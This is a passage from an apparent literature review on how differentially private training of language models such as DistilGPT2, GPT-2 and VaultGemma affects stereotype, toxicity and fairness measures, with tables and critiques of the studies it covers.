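All six measures were higher after private fine-tuning than after ordinary fine-tuning. However, the toxicity and sentiment measures average absolute differences between single completions, so they can rise without any gender bias. If every completion has a 2% chance of being toxic, whatever the gender in the prompt, exactly one completion will be toxic in about 4% of pairs, and the toxicity measure will be about 0.04. If the chance is 10%, the measure will be 0.18, so a model that is more toxic toward everyone will seem more biased.

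Comparing average toxicity for male and female prompts avoids this problem, because chance differences in the two directions cancel. The table below gives those averages and the share of StereoSet race and religion items on which each model preferred the stereotype.

| Model | Toxicity, male prompts | Toxicity, female prompts | Gap | Stereotype score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.074 | 0.092 | 0.018 | 60.2 |
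| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.019 | 0.035 | 0.016 | 57.3 |
| DP, ε = 3 | 0.068 | 0.120 | 0.052 | 60.1 |
| DP, ε = 10 | 0.052 | 0.131 | 0.079 | 58.4 |
| DP, ε = 20 | 0.080 | 0.167 | 0.087 | 58.2 |

Srivastava and colleagues also fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on the smaller WikiText-2 collection and tested it for stereotypes about race and religion. They report that stronger privacy again led the model to favor the stereotype more often.

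### The untuned model or the ordinarily tuned one

On StereoSet, every private model had a higher stereotype score than the ordinarily tuned model, but none had a higher score than the model before fine-tuning. The private models therefore improved less than the ordinary one did, but they didn't become more stereotyped.

In counts rather than percentages, the untuned model preferred the stereotype on 627 of 1,041 items. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this number by 31, to 596, while private fine-tuning reduced it by 1 at ε = 3, by 19 at ε = 10 and by 21 at ε = 20. One would expect this pattern if DP simply kept the model closer to its untuned state.

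Some of these differences may be due to chance. At ε = 20, the private model preferred the stereotype on ten more items than the ordinary model. That difference would be significant at the usual 5% level only if the two models disagreed on no more than about 26 items. The difference of 30 items at ε = 3 is more robust, since it would be significant even if they disagreed on 230. Srivastava and colleagues describe the StereoSet differences as small and leave StereoSet out of their main set of measures.

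The right baseline depends on whether fine-tuning without DP is lawful. If it is, a developer should compare the private model with the ordinarily tuned one, because the difference between them is the effect of DP. A hospital that may not use its patients' letters without DP should compare the private model with the untuned one, and in that comparison the StereoSet results give no reason to avoid private fine-tuning.

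The toxicity results are worse for DP, because all three private models had a larger gap between female and male prompts than either baseline. At ε = 20 the gap was about five times as large as before fine-tuning. The private models' completions of female prompts were more toxic than the untuned model's, while their completions of male prompts were about as toxic or less so. The size of the effect depends on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. As a ratio, toxicity was 85% higher for female prompts than for male prompts after ordinary fine-tuning and 76% higher at ε = 3, but 151% higher at ε = 10 and 108% at ε = 20.

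### A gap that grows as privacy loosens

The toxicity gap is smallest at ε = 3, where there is most noise, and grows at ε = 10 and again at ε = 20. If noise were obscuring the rarer associations, the gap should be largest at ε = 3. Srivastava and colleagues describe a general decline in bias as ε rises, with occasional spikes, but in this table the toxicity gap widens.

Clipping might explain the pattern, though the stereotype score falls as ε rises, which is evidence against this explanation. The limit C was 0.1 at every privacy budget, so reducing the noise could bring the model closer to the exaggerated association that clipping favors, as in the nurse example. That should raise the stereotype score as well.

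Neither account explains why private fine-tuning on an encyclopedia made completions of female prompts more toxic than before, when ordinary fine-tuning cut their toxicity by more than half. Part of the reason may be that, as Srivastava and colleagues note, their private models produce nonsensical tokens in long completions, which an automatic toxicity classifier could misjudge. But this would widen the gap between female and male prompts only if it happened more often after female prompts.

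The training settings are another possible cause. All the models used the same learning rate, three passes through the data and a batch size of 16, which is very small for private training. Better settings might have narrowed the gap, though tuning was not a reliable fix in tests by Demelius and colleagues.

### What the gradients show

To find the cause, Srivastava and colleagues took sentences from WikiText-2 with at least five gendered words and split them into a mostly female set and a mostly male set. The female set had larger gradients and higher perplexity with and without DP, and DP widened the gap in gradients.

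This supports part of the argument, but female-heavy text does not necessarily contradict a stereotype. For example, a passage about a nurse and her daughters belongs in the female set but fits the stereotype. If the collection contains less text about women, as is likely for Wikipedia, the result may be another case of private training working less well for an underrepresented group. Nobody compared the gradients of sentences about male nurses with those of sentences about female nurses.

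A second test came closer. Srivastava and colleagues changed male words to female ones in half of the text and did the reverse in the other half, so that people appeared in contexts that had belonged to the other gender. After ten passes through the data, the results were as follows.

| Training | Gradient size, female words in male contexts relative to the reverse | Perplexity, female words in male contexts | Perplexity, male words in female contexts | Toxicity bias |
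|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DP | 1.012 | 37.0 | 37.6 | 0.027 |
| DP, ε = 50 | 1.019 | 57.8 | 58.8 | 0.098 |
| DP, ε = 50, with CDA | 1.008 | 55.6 | 56.7 | 0.065 |

Differential privacy increased the difference in gradient size from 1.2% to 1.9%, while toxicity bias rose to 3.6 times its earlier level. Such a small difference in gradients seems unlikely to explain the large change in bias. The results also conflict with the argument's claim that text the model predicts worse has larger gradients. The models predicted male words in female contexts slightly worse, but those texts had smaller gradients.

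### How far augmentation reduced the effect

If the cause is an imbalance between common and rare associations, balancing the data should help. Srivastava and colleagues therefore applied CDA with a list of 124 pairs of gendered words, so that "she" would occur with "doctor" as often as "he" did. The method was crude because some swaps, such as "governor" with "matron" and "tutors" with "governesses", changed a person's job or status as well as their gender.

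Counterfactual data augmentation lowered every measure of gender bias in the private models. In the swapped-word test, it removed a little under half of the increase in toxicity bias that came with differential privacy, leaving that bias at 2.4 times the non-private level. Perplexity hardly changed. Srivastava and colleagues take this as evidence that bias isn't just a by-product of poor prediction. The result shows that two models with similar perplexity can differ in bias, but weaker prediction could still account for some of the difference in bias between private and non-private models.

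They also applied CDA to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the training data and measured how much bias DP added at each level, averaged over four privacy budgets. The correlations between the amount of CDA and the added bias were:

- **Gender count:** −0.97
- **Occupations:** −0.73
- **Toxicity:** −0.71
- **Sentiment:** −0.28

All four correlations are in the hoped-for direction, but each is based on only five data points. With that few, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and only the one for gender count meets that threshold.

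These results support CDA as a remedy more than they support the proposed cause. CDA also lowers bias in models trained without DP, and balanced data would probably help regardless of what made the private models more biased. The evidence is limited to male and female words. Srivastava and colleagues point out that race, religion and other social categories are harder to swap, because individual words often don't express them. The added copies also weaken privacy.

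### Evidence from later models

The closest recent evidence on how private fine-tuning treats rare patterns is about facts, not stereotypes. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times per pass through the data. They kept the clipping limit at C = 1 and varied only the noise. Without noise, the pretrained model learned even the facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it learned only those that appeared 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none, although the most frequent had appeared 900 times by the end of training.

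Noise was clearly the main obstacle here, which counts against an explanation based mostly on clipping. But unlike an invented fact, a sentence about a male nurse conflicts with an association the model learned in pretraining.

Ramesh and colleagues also tested how fine-tuning GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on new Wikipedia articles affects its earlier knowledge. Private fine-tuning did not significantly change its accuracy on articles from its original training data, and it preserved the ranking of possible next tokens on that text. If stereotypes from pretraining persist in the same way, a privately tuned model should score about as badly on StereoSet as it did before tuning, which is what happened with DistilGPT2 at ε = 3.

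No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the DistilGPT2 experiment on a newer generative language model. Çano and Habernal cite that experiment's finding that DP increases bias, but they measured only the quality and usefulness of their models' text. Islam and colleagues studied classifiers rather than generative models. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, lists as an open question whether reducing memorization also changes how often models produce racial stereotypes or toxic text. *Not All Minorities Are Equal* (2026) examines private image generators and concludes that a group's share of the data does not fully explain how privacy affects fairness.

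Tenorio and colleagues ran the closest test on a current language model, but they studied VaultGemma and left privately fine-tuned models to future work. Unlike a privately fine-tuned model, VaultGemma had no earlier non-private stage from which to inherit stereotypes. On most of their sentence-scoring tests, it scored the stereotyped sentence higher less often than comparable non-private models did.

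## The view that private training leaves stereotypes alone or weakens them

Some researchers expect differential privacy (DP) to have little effect on stereotypes, or even to weaken them. They reason that a stereotype is a common pattern in text, while DP mainly limits what a model learns from rare ones. Matzken, Eger and Habernal (2023) make this argument about fine-tuning in *Trade-Offs Between Fairness and Privacy in Language Modeling*. A pretrained model already associates programmers with men, so it easily predicts another text about a male programmer. The text's gradient is therefore small, and clipping doesn't change it. The African American English tweets in the 2019 experiments were different because they were rare in the training data.

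Srivastava and colleagues could accept all of this, because their argument is about the rarer texts that contradict a stereotype. If the private data contain very few such texts, or an ordinary model would learn very little from them, private and ordinary fine-tuning should leave the stereotype about equally strong.

The claim that DP weakens stereotypes concerns pretraining, before the model has learned any. Tenorio and colleagues suggest that DP-SGD makes it harder for a model to memorize which groups and attributes frequently occur together. But it isn't obvious why DP would stop a model from learning frequent pairings.

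The training settings in the technical report *VaultGemma* allow a rough estimate of whether the noise would hide a stereotype. Each batch held about 518,000 sequences, and the noise in any one direction had a standard deviation of 0.61 times the clipping limit C. If one sequence in 10,000 contains a certain stereotype, a batch has about 52 such sequences. If each pushes the model 0.05C in the same direction, their combined push is 2.6C, more than four times the noise. Over 100,000 steps, even much weaker regularities would be distinguishable from the noise.

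Extraction tests also suggest that VaultGemma retains text that appears often in its training data. When Diwan and colleagues gave it five tries at each repeated passage instead of one, the share it completed exactly rose from 7.6% to 9.8%. If private pretraining does weaken stereotypes, it may do so by making the model worse at nearly everything.

### Private fine-tuning on BookCorpus

Matzken and colleagues tested their argument on GPT-2 medium, which has about 355 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on 3.6 million sentences from BookCorpus, a collection of free books by unpublished authors. To save memory, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and learns a small correction to some of its weight matrices. They trained only 0.39 million added parameters, about 0.1% of the model's size.

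Matzken and colleagues trained six versions: one in the ordinary way, one with CDA, one with extra dropout, one with DP, and two that combined DP with CDA or dropout. They give no privacy budget for the private versions. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and earlier researchers had proposed it to weaken gender associations.

They measured bias with StereoSet and two other tests:

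- **BEC-Pro** has 5,400 sentences that pair a person with a profession. The score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the male version, such as "This man is a carpenter", to the female one.
- **SEAT** (the Sentence Encoder Association Test) compares the model's internal representations of sentences. It measures, for example, whether male names lie closer to career words and female names closer to family words. An effect size of 0 means no association.

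The last column of the table gives the share of training texts that a membership inference attack caught.

| Model | SEAT, average effect | StereoSet SS | BEC-Pro | Perplexity | Members caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before tuning | 0.101 | 66.2 | 43.7 | – | – |
| Ordinary tuning | 0.177 | 66.5 | 59.1 | 17.8 | 6.0% |
| CDA | 0.256 | 66.2 | 55.1 | 18.0 | 7.6% |
| Dropout | 0.226 | 66.9 | 66.6 | 18.1 | 6.0% |
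| DP | 0.101 | 66.2 | 43.6 | 91.2 | 5.8% |
| CDA and DP | 0.101 | 66.1 | 43.7 | 34.4 | 2.9% |
| Dropout and DP | 0.101 | 66.2 | 43.7 | 91.2 | 5.1% |

Matzken and colleagues conclude that DP has a negligible effect on bias in language modeling. Ordinary tuning, by contrast, shifted the model from a mild preference for female sentences on BEC-Pro to a somewhat stronger preference for male ones. Neither of the debiasing methods, dropout and CDA, was reliable on its own. Dropout raised the BEC-Pro score further, and CDA gave the largest SEAT effect of all.

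In this form, BEC-Pro provides little evidence about stereotypes because its score measures a general preference for male or female words. A third of its professions are male-dominated, a third female-dominated and a third balanced, so a model that always made the carpenter a man and the receptionist a woman could still score a perfect 50.

### How little the private models changed

The private model's bias scores are almost identical to those of GPT-2 before tuning. Five of the six SEAT results match to three decimal places, and the sixth differs by 0.001. Both models also have a StereoSet language model score of 91.65. The private model's perplexity on the books was 91, compared with 18 after ordinary tuning, so it may have learned almost nothing from them.

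The training settings make this likely. The private runs used batches of 256 examples and the others used batches of 16, with the same learning rate and the same three passes through the data. The private model without CDA therefore took a sixteenth as many steps as the ordinary one, and each step was noisy. Matzken and colleagues say that DP might have had more effect if they had trained the whole network.

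This null result is weak evidence about whether DP distorts what a model learns, because the model barely changed. It does fit Srivastava and colleagues' finding that the stereotype score of DistilGPT2, trained privately at ε = 3, also stayed close to its starting point.

The使用 of both CDA and DP gave a perplexity of 34, which suggests that the model learned a good deal more about the books, yet its bias scores hardly moved either. Matzken and colleagues could not explain why augmentation helped the private model so much when it did nothing for the ordinary one. It may have helped because the added copies gave the private run up to twice as many steps. Extra steps would help a run that had stopped much too early, but not one that had already learned most of what it could.

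Still, five of this model's six SEAT results match those of untuned GPT-2 to three decimal places, so training did not much affect how it represents those sentences. Part of its training text also had the gender words swapped, which should have limited any increase in gender bias. The result is therefore better evidence for combining CDA with DP than for using DP alone.

The membership inference results are no more informative. The attack compares a text's probability under the tuned model and under untuned GPT-2, and flags it as training data if tuning has raised its probability enough. Matzken and colleagues set the threshold so that the attack would wrongly flag at most 10% of texts. It caught only 6% of the ordinary model's training texts, fewer than the 10% it would have caught by flagging 10% of all texts at random. Because the attack fails even against this unprotected model, it can't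 show how much protection the other methods add.

They nevertheless report that CDA and DP together reduced leakage more than DP alone, from 5.8% to 2.9%. As they point out, swapping words in a sentence changes its loss even without training, which affects the comparison the attack makes. They also caution that a better result against an attack doesn't imply a stronger formal guarantee.

### A language model with private pretraining

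VaultGemma allows a more direct test of whether DP stops stereotypes from forming, because Google applied DP-SGD throughout its pretraining. According to the blog post *VaultGemma*, it was the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy when Google released it in September 2025.

Google trained VaultGemma on the same 13-trillion-token mixture as Gemma 2, consisting mostly of English web pages, code and science articles. It had filtered the mixture to reduce unsafe text and some personal information, which may also have removed some openly prejudiced passages. At about 530 million tokens per step, VaultGemma processed some 53 trillion tokens, or about four passes through the data, so it had many chances to learn a widespread stereotype.

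VaultGemma scores lower than the non-private Gemma 3 1B on all seven standard benchmarks listed in Google's model card, *VaultGemma 1B*, but the gap varies a good deal between tasks. It is small on SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social situations (46.2% for VaultGemma against 49.3% for Gemma 3), and much larger on the easy science questions of ARC-Easy (51.8% against 71.3%). On the harder ARC-Challenge, VaultGemma scored 26.5%, close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

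VaultGemma is also less factually accurate. Ramesh and colleagues had several models write Wikipedia articles and checked what share of the claims the real articles supported. On science topics, the share was 39.5% for VaultGemma, 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B. It was 39.1% for GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, which OpenAI trained before any of those articles were on Wikipedia, whereas VaultGemma's training data probably included them.

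### Scoring pairs of sentences

Tenorio and colleagues compared VaultGemma with two non-private models, Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 2 2B. All three were base models, which had not been instruction-tuned to follow requests. For the first group of tests, the researchers computed the average log-probability per token of each sentence, without having the models generate text, and counted how often the stereotyped version had the higher average.

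Besides StereoSet, they used two sets of sentence pairs. CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 pairs in nine categories, including race, age and disability. One sentence in each pair expresses a stereotype about a disadvantaged group, and the other is nearly identical but doesn't. The WinoBias sentences mention people by occupation, and those in each pair differ only in the gender of a pronoun. The table gives the stereotype scores.

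| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, filling in a word | 62.6 | 64.4 | 66.6 |
| StereoSet, choosing the next sentence | 52.0 | 54.1 | 57.6 |
| WinoBias type 1 | 50.3 | 58.8 | 62.1 |
| WinoBias type 2 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 58.0 | 63.0 | 64.3 |

VaultGemma was closest to 50 on every test except WinoBias type 2, where the three models were about equal. Its StereoSet language model scores were slightly lower than the others' (when filling in a word, 97.0 against 97.2 for both other models; when choosing a sentence, 86.9 against 88.5 and 90.3). It still had the best ICAT on both parts, at 72.5 and 83.5. Gemma 3 1B scored 69.3 and 81.3, and Gemma 2 2B scored 65.0 and 76.7.

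The advantage varied by category. On CrowS-Pairs, VaultGemma scored 62.9 for stereotypes about physical appearance, while the other models scored 74.2 and 73.0. For socioeconomic status it scored 62.1, against 70.8 and 70.9. But VaultGemma and Gemma 3 1B had the same scores for religion and for nationality, and Gemma 3 1B was less stereotyped about disability (61.0 against 64.4). Private pretraining also did not prevent stereotypes from forming. For gender on the fill-in part of StereoSet, VaultGemma preferred the stereotype 69.4% of the time, compared with 69.9% for Gemma 3 1B.

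Tenorio and colleagues propose that clipping and noise smooth the model's probabilities, making it less confident in the stereotyped option. Smoothing alone isn't enough to explain the scores, because the stereotype score measures only how often the model prefers the stereotyped option, not how strongly. If smoothing changes a 60–40 split in favor of a stereotype to 52–48, the model still prefers the stereotype and the score stays the same. Private training must therefore have changed which option the model preferred on some items.

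Tenorio and colleagues find support for their explanation in the two types of WinoBias sentence. A type 1 sentence resembles "The mechanic called the receptionist because he had found the fault", where you need to know what mechanics do to tell who "he" is. A type 2 sentence resembles "The mechanic called the receptionist and asked her for the file", where grammar alone shows that "her" means the receptionist. Private training appeared to reduce bias on type 1 but not type 2. They infer that it weakens learned stereotypes and makes little difference where a model can rely on syntax.

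The type 2 scores fit that account poorly. In these sentences, grammar shows whom the pronoun refers to, but "her" and "him" are equally grammatical. VaultGemma's score of 61.6 therefore means that it preferred the pronoun matching the occupation's stereotype about as often as the non-private models did. Its associations between gender and occupation seem to be intact when the reference is clear. It may have shown no preference on type 1 partly because it failed to identify whom the pronoun referred to.

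### Bias in what the models write

For the second group of tests, the models continued prompts with up to 50 tokens of their own. BOLD takes its prompts from Wikipedia, and HolisticBias builds them from templates and more than 600 descriptions of people. Tenorio and colleagues compared the continuations for men and women, and for White and Black people, on three automatic measures:

- **Regard** is a classifier's judgment of whether the text presents the person positively, neutrally or negatively.
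- **Sentiment** is the overall tone of the text, which a program calculates from a list of scored words and some rules about context.
- **Toxicity** is the share of texts that a classifier rates as abusive.

For regard and sentiment, the bias gap is the average absolute difference between the groups' shares of positive, neutral and negative texts. On BOLD, for example, Gemma 3 1B wrote positively about women 8.05 percentage points more often than about men. The differences for neutral and negative regard were 6.40 and 1.64 points, so the gap is 5.36 points. For toxicity, the gap is the difference between the groups' shares of toxic texts.

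| Measure | Prompts | Groups | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regard | BOLD | Gender | 0.75 | 5.36 | 3.98 |
| Regard | BOLD | Race | 1.01 | 1.80 | 2.34 |
| Regard | HolisticBias | Gender | 2.35 | 0.90 | 1.96 |
| Regard | HolisticBias | Race | 3.37 | 4.28 | 4.95 |
| Sentiment | BOLD | Gender | 2.60 | 6.46 | 2.25 |
| Sentiment | BOLD | Race | 3.09 | 2.80 | 3.81 |
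| Sentiment | HolisticBias | Gender | 2.15 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment | HolisticBias | Race | 1.73 | 1.68 | 2.12 |
| Toxicity | BOLD | Gender | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Toxicity | BOLD | Race | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Toxicity | HolisticBias | Gender | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| Toxicity | HolisticBias | Race | 0.79 | 2.10 | 2.05 |

VaultGemma had the smallest gap in 4 of the 12 comparisons, as expected if all three models were equally biased. It did well on regard but never had the smallest gap on sentiment. For gender, its regard gap was by far the smallest of the three on BOLD prompts but the largest on HolisticBias prompts.

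The toxicity figures for BOLD mean little, because less than half a percent of the texts about any group were toxic. On HolisticBias, VaultGemma produced toxic text less often than Gemma 3 1B for every group. Its rates were 3.0% for prompts about Black people and 2.2% for prompts about White people, compared with 5.3% and 3.2% for Gemma 3 1B. The gap between these two groups was less than half as large for VaultGemma in percentage points, but the ratio fell less, from about 1.7 to 1.4.

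Unlike StereoSet, these measures detect differences in tone between groups, not the content of a stereotype. A model could describe every female character warmly as a devoted mother and score no worse than one that gave men and women the same range of roles. Their weak agreement with sentence scoring is therefore not very surprising.

### Questions and decisions near chance

The two remaining kinds of test were too hard for these models. BBQ is a multiple-choice test about short stories involving two people from different groups. Some stories contain the answer. When a story doesn't, the right choice is "Can't be determined", but a biased model picks the person the stereotype suggests. Tenorio and colleagues used 8,000 items on gender, nationality, race and religion.

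VaultGemma answered correctly on 31% to 36% of the stories that contain the answer, depending on the category, and Gemma 3 1B on 34% to 41%. Guessing would give 33%. On the open stories, all three models had stereotype scores between 46 and 52. Tenorio and colleagues rightly set these scores aside, because a model that picks letters arbitrarily will also score about 50.

They apply the same judgment to Gemma 2 2B, but its accuracy was 45% to 50%, clearly above guessing. The model had the highest stereotype score on all five sentence tests but showed no consistent preference for the stereotyped answer on BBQ. This modestly supports their broader point that a bias in a model's probabilities may not appear in its answers.

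In the last kind of test, the models predicted a person's income from US census data, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a German loan applicant was a good credit risk. The prompts included zero, four or eight solved examples. The researchers tried choosing the examples at random, balancing them across groups and outcomes, telling the model to ignore race or sex, and removing that attribute.

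Most results were close to the 50% that guessing would give. The best came from four balanced examples on the income task.

| Income task, four balanced examples | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma | 54.3% | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 66.3% | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.7% | 0.07 | 0.11 |

VaultGemma could hardly do the task, which may be why it looks fairest here. A model that gives everyone the same answer has no gap between groups. The order of the models also changed when the examples in the prompt were random or their number was different. Tenorio and colleagues conclude that the gaps depended more on the prompt than on the model.

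Some entries are artifacts. With eight examples on the credit task, VaultGemma has an accuracy of 0% and gaps of zero under all four strategies, presumably because it gave no usable answers. One possible reason is that eight credit records are longer than the 1,024-token sequences Google trained it on.

### The missing twin

Even the sentence scores can't show what effect DP had, because no non-private model otherwise matches VaultGemma. Gemma 3 1B is the same size, but Google trained it on different data with a newer recipe. Google trained Gemma 2 2B on the same data mixture, but it is twice as large. Any difference between VaultGemma and either model could have a cause other than privacy.

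How much the models' different data and training recipes matter depends on the test. In the fact-checking by Ramesh and colleagues, the two non-private models scored within 0.1 points of each other on science topics, while VaultGemma scored about 11 points lower. Differences in data or recipe are unlikely to explain that gap. But on StereoSet, the non-private models differed from each other by 2.2 points when filling in a word and 3.5 when choosing a sentence. VaultGemma differed from Gemma 3 1B by only 1.7 and 2.1 points on the same tasks, so ordinary differences between models could account for the whole effect.

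CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias type 1 are better evidence for an effect of DP. VaultGemma scored 4.9 points below Gemma 3 1B on CrowS-Pairs and 8.6 points below it on WinoBias type 1, while the non-private models differed by only 1.4 and 3.3 points. Still, two comparison models are very few for judging how much these scores normally vary.

A proper comparison model would have 1 billion parameters and VaultGemma's architecture, data and batch size, but would be trained without clipping or noise. Newer work has not made this comparison. Ramesh and colleagues also had to use VaultGemma for their September 2026 tests of private pretraining, and they tested facts, not stereotypes.

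### Adding noise to the text itself

One earlier experiment did include a matching model trained without privacy protection, though it used a different privacy method. In *Characterizing Stereotypical Bias from Privacy-preserving Pre-Training*, Arnold, Gröbner and Schreiner (2024) trained identical copies of BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in missing words. They trained one copy on ordinary web text and the others on text in which a program had randomly replaced words with similar ones.

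The program, Madlib, looks up each word separately in GloVe, a table that represents 400,000 words as lists of 300 numbers, so that words with similar uses lie close together. It then adds random noise to those numbers and outputs the word nearest to the result. At the milder of two noise levels, "nurses" became "pharmacists" in one run and "physicians" in another, and "Haiti" became "Vanuatu" or "Cuba". Words often stayed the same.

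This gives a weaker kind of guarantee, called metric differential privacy. For any two words w and w′ and any output v,

Pr[M(w) = v] ≤ e^(ε · d(w, w′)) · Pr[M(w′) = v]

where d(w, w′) is the distance between the words in GloVe. An observer who sees the output can't easily tell which of several similar words the author wrote, but the protection fades as the words become less alike. The values of ε that Arnold and colleagues used, 10 and 5, are therefore not comparable with those of DP-SGD.

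The table shows the overall stereotype score and the scores for some of the categories that changed most. The first row gives pseudo-perplexity, a version of perplexity for models that fill in missing words.

| | Original text | ε = 10 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-perplexity | 94 | 503 | 2,056 |
| StereoSet, filling in a word | 60.5 | 57.1 | 53.8 |
| StereoSet, choosing the next sentence | 57.2 | 55.0 | 52.3 |
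| StereoSet, filling in a word, religion only | 59.0 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| CrowS-Pairs, sexual orientation | 67.9 | 61.9 | 51.2 |
| CrowS-Pairs, physical appearance | 47.6 | 61.9 | 49.2 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 52.3 | 54.5 | 56.4 |

Average stereotype scores on StereoSet fell as the noise increased, and since the models differed only in their training text, the noise must have caused the decline. But it also ruined the models' command of language, as their pseudo-perplexities show. Stereotyping about religion rose on the fill-in part of StereoSet despite the lower average, though only by about five items. On CrowS-Pairs, scores for race rose steadily, while those for physical appearance rose and then fell back.

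Word replacement changes the text before training begins, so exchanging "nurses" for "physicians" can break the link between a gender and an occupation. DP-SGD instead leaves every sentence intact and limits only its influence on the model. Replacement can also introduce bias, because GloVe was trained on human writing and its distances reflect stereotypes about gender and race. A word's nearest neighbors may therefore be the words a stereotype would suggest.

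## The view that the conflict can be avoided

Other researchers accept that DP-SGD can harm some groups but think developers can avoid most of the harm. They attribute it to training settings copied from non-private models or to the standard way of clipping gradients, both of which developers can change. A 2019 theorem seems to conflict with this view, because it shows that no useful classifier can be both private and exactly fair.

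### An impossibility theorem and its limits

Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019), in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, asked whether a classifier can be both private and fair. Their best-known result is that no learning algorithm can satisfy pure differential privacy (δ = 0), always meet equal opportunity, and still be more accurate than a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same answer.

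Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, found a gap in the original proof, which relies on two groups having different true positive rates in a case where both rates are actually 1. Agarwal's replacement has three steps:

1. Under pure DP, a classifier that has any chance of emerging from one dataset must have some chance of emerging from a neighboring one. Otherwise a positive probability would have to be at most e^ε times zero. A chain of neighbors connects any two datasets, so the classifier has some chance of emerging from all of them.
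2. If the algorithm never produces an unfair classifier, every classifier it can produce must therefore be fair on every dataset.
3. Only constant classifiers pass that test. Suppose a classifier rejects a certain kind of loan applicant in group A and approves a certain kind in group B. Now imagine a population made up of those two kinds, in which nearly all the A applicants would repay and nearly all the B applicants would not. The classifier rejects every A applicant who would repay and approves every B applicant who would.

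The same argument excludes approximate fairness, but only if the algorithm must achieve it with certainty. Each link in the chain can shrink the probability by a factor of e^ε. With ε = 1 and two datasets that differ in 100 records, an algorithm that always produces a given classifier from one dataset need only produce it from the other with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The theorem therefore doesn't exclude an algorithm that is unfair so rarely that nobody would ever see it happen. Cummings and colleagues proved in the same paper that a private learner can be approximately fair with high probability, and they gave an efficient algorithm for it.

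*Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2018) had already presented two algorithms designed to provide both differential privacy and equalized odds. They don't contradict the theorem because they allow δ > 0, as *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) points out. DP-SGD also allows δ > 0. Its Gaussian noise could in principle produce almost any model, so it can't guarantee fairness with certainty, but neither can ordinary training from a random starting point.

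*On the Incompatibility of Accuracy and Equal Opportunity* (Pinzón et al., 2024) shows that, even without privacy, the most accurate classifier that satisfies exact equal opportunity is a constant one for some data sources. For example, suppose a lender knows only which of two equally large groups an applicant belongs to, and that 40% of group A and 60% of group B would repay. Approving B and rejecting A is right 60% of the time, but the true positive rate is 100% for B and 0% for A. Any rule that equalizes these rates is right only 50% of the time, the same as approving everyone.

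### More data and wider margins

A more useful question is how far private training can move a model's fairness from where it would otherwise have been. Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, proved an upper limit. If h is the non-private model and h′ the private one, a group's accuracy under the two models differs by at most

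E[L/|ρ|] · ‖h − h′‖

Here ‖h − h′‖ is the distance between the models' parameters. The margin ρ is the score that h gives the right answer minus its highest score for a wrong one, and L limits how fast the margin can change as the parameters move. E is the average over the members of the group.

With L = 2 and a distance of 0.01, a group's accuracy can change by at most 4 percentage points if its margins are 0.5, and by at most 20 points if they are 0.1. Up to logarithmic factors, the distance between the models is proportional to √p/n for p parameters and n training examples, so ten times as much data would reduce these limits to 0.4 and 2 points.

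Mangold and colleagues regard the cases behind the impossibility theorems as unrealistic, and their bound supports optimism when data are plentiful. But they proved the bound on the distance between the models trained with and without noise only for strongly convex losses, where both are trained toward the same best model. In a neural network, the noise may lead to a quite different model. Their overall bound also allows a large disparity between groups when one group has much narrower margins.

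### A possibility theorem for multilingual models

In *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence*, Rust and Søgaard (2023) present a theorem that suggests the conflict can be avoided. They call a model linguistically fair if its loss is the same in every language, and perfectly compressed if it represents a sentence and its translations identically at every layer. A perfectly compressed model is linguistically fair because identical representations lead to identical performance.

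Under Rust and Søgaard's theorem, such a model is also differentially private if its training text is parallel, meaning every sentence appears in every language. With 15 languages, the model cannot distinguish a sentence from its 14 translations. This is a form of k-anonymity, in which each record looks the same as at least k − 1 others. They argue that k-anonymity becomes differential privacy with ε = 0 because training starts from random parameters and samples its data at random.

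That last step is doubtful. If ε = 0, removing a record never changes the probability of any outcome. Removing all the records, one at a time, wouldn't change it either, so the model can't have learned anything from them. K-anonymity also doesn't protect what the records have in common. If a phone number appears in all 15 versions of a letter, deleting the French version leaves 14 others to learn it from. Rust and Søgaard concede that an attacker could still obtain a social security number from the model. The attacker would only be unable to tell in which language it had leaked, which does little to protect the person whose number it is.

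The other assumptions also fit language models poorly. A model that represents a French sentence and its Turkish translation identically at every layer will predict the same next word for both, so it can't continue each in its own language. Private messages rarely exist in 15 languages, and a developer who translated them would turn each into 15 records, which weakens the privacy guarantee for the person who wrote the message. Rust and Søgaard acknowledge that perfect compression and clean parallel data are rare in practice.

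They fine-tuned XLM-R Base, a 277-million-parameter model pretrained on 100 languages, on two tasks: labeling parts of speech and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They did this at values of ε from 1 to 30, and without DP. The training text came from seven languages and the test text from seven others. They measured compression by how often the sentence closest to a given one in the model's representations was its translation.

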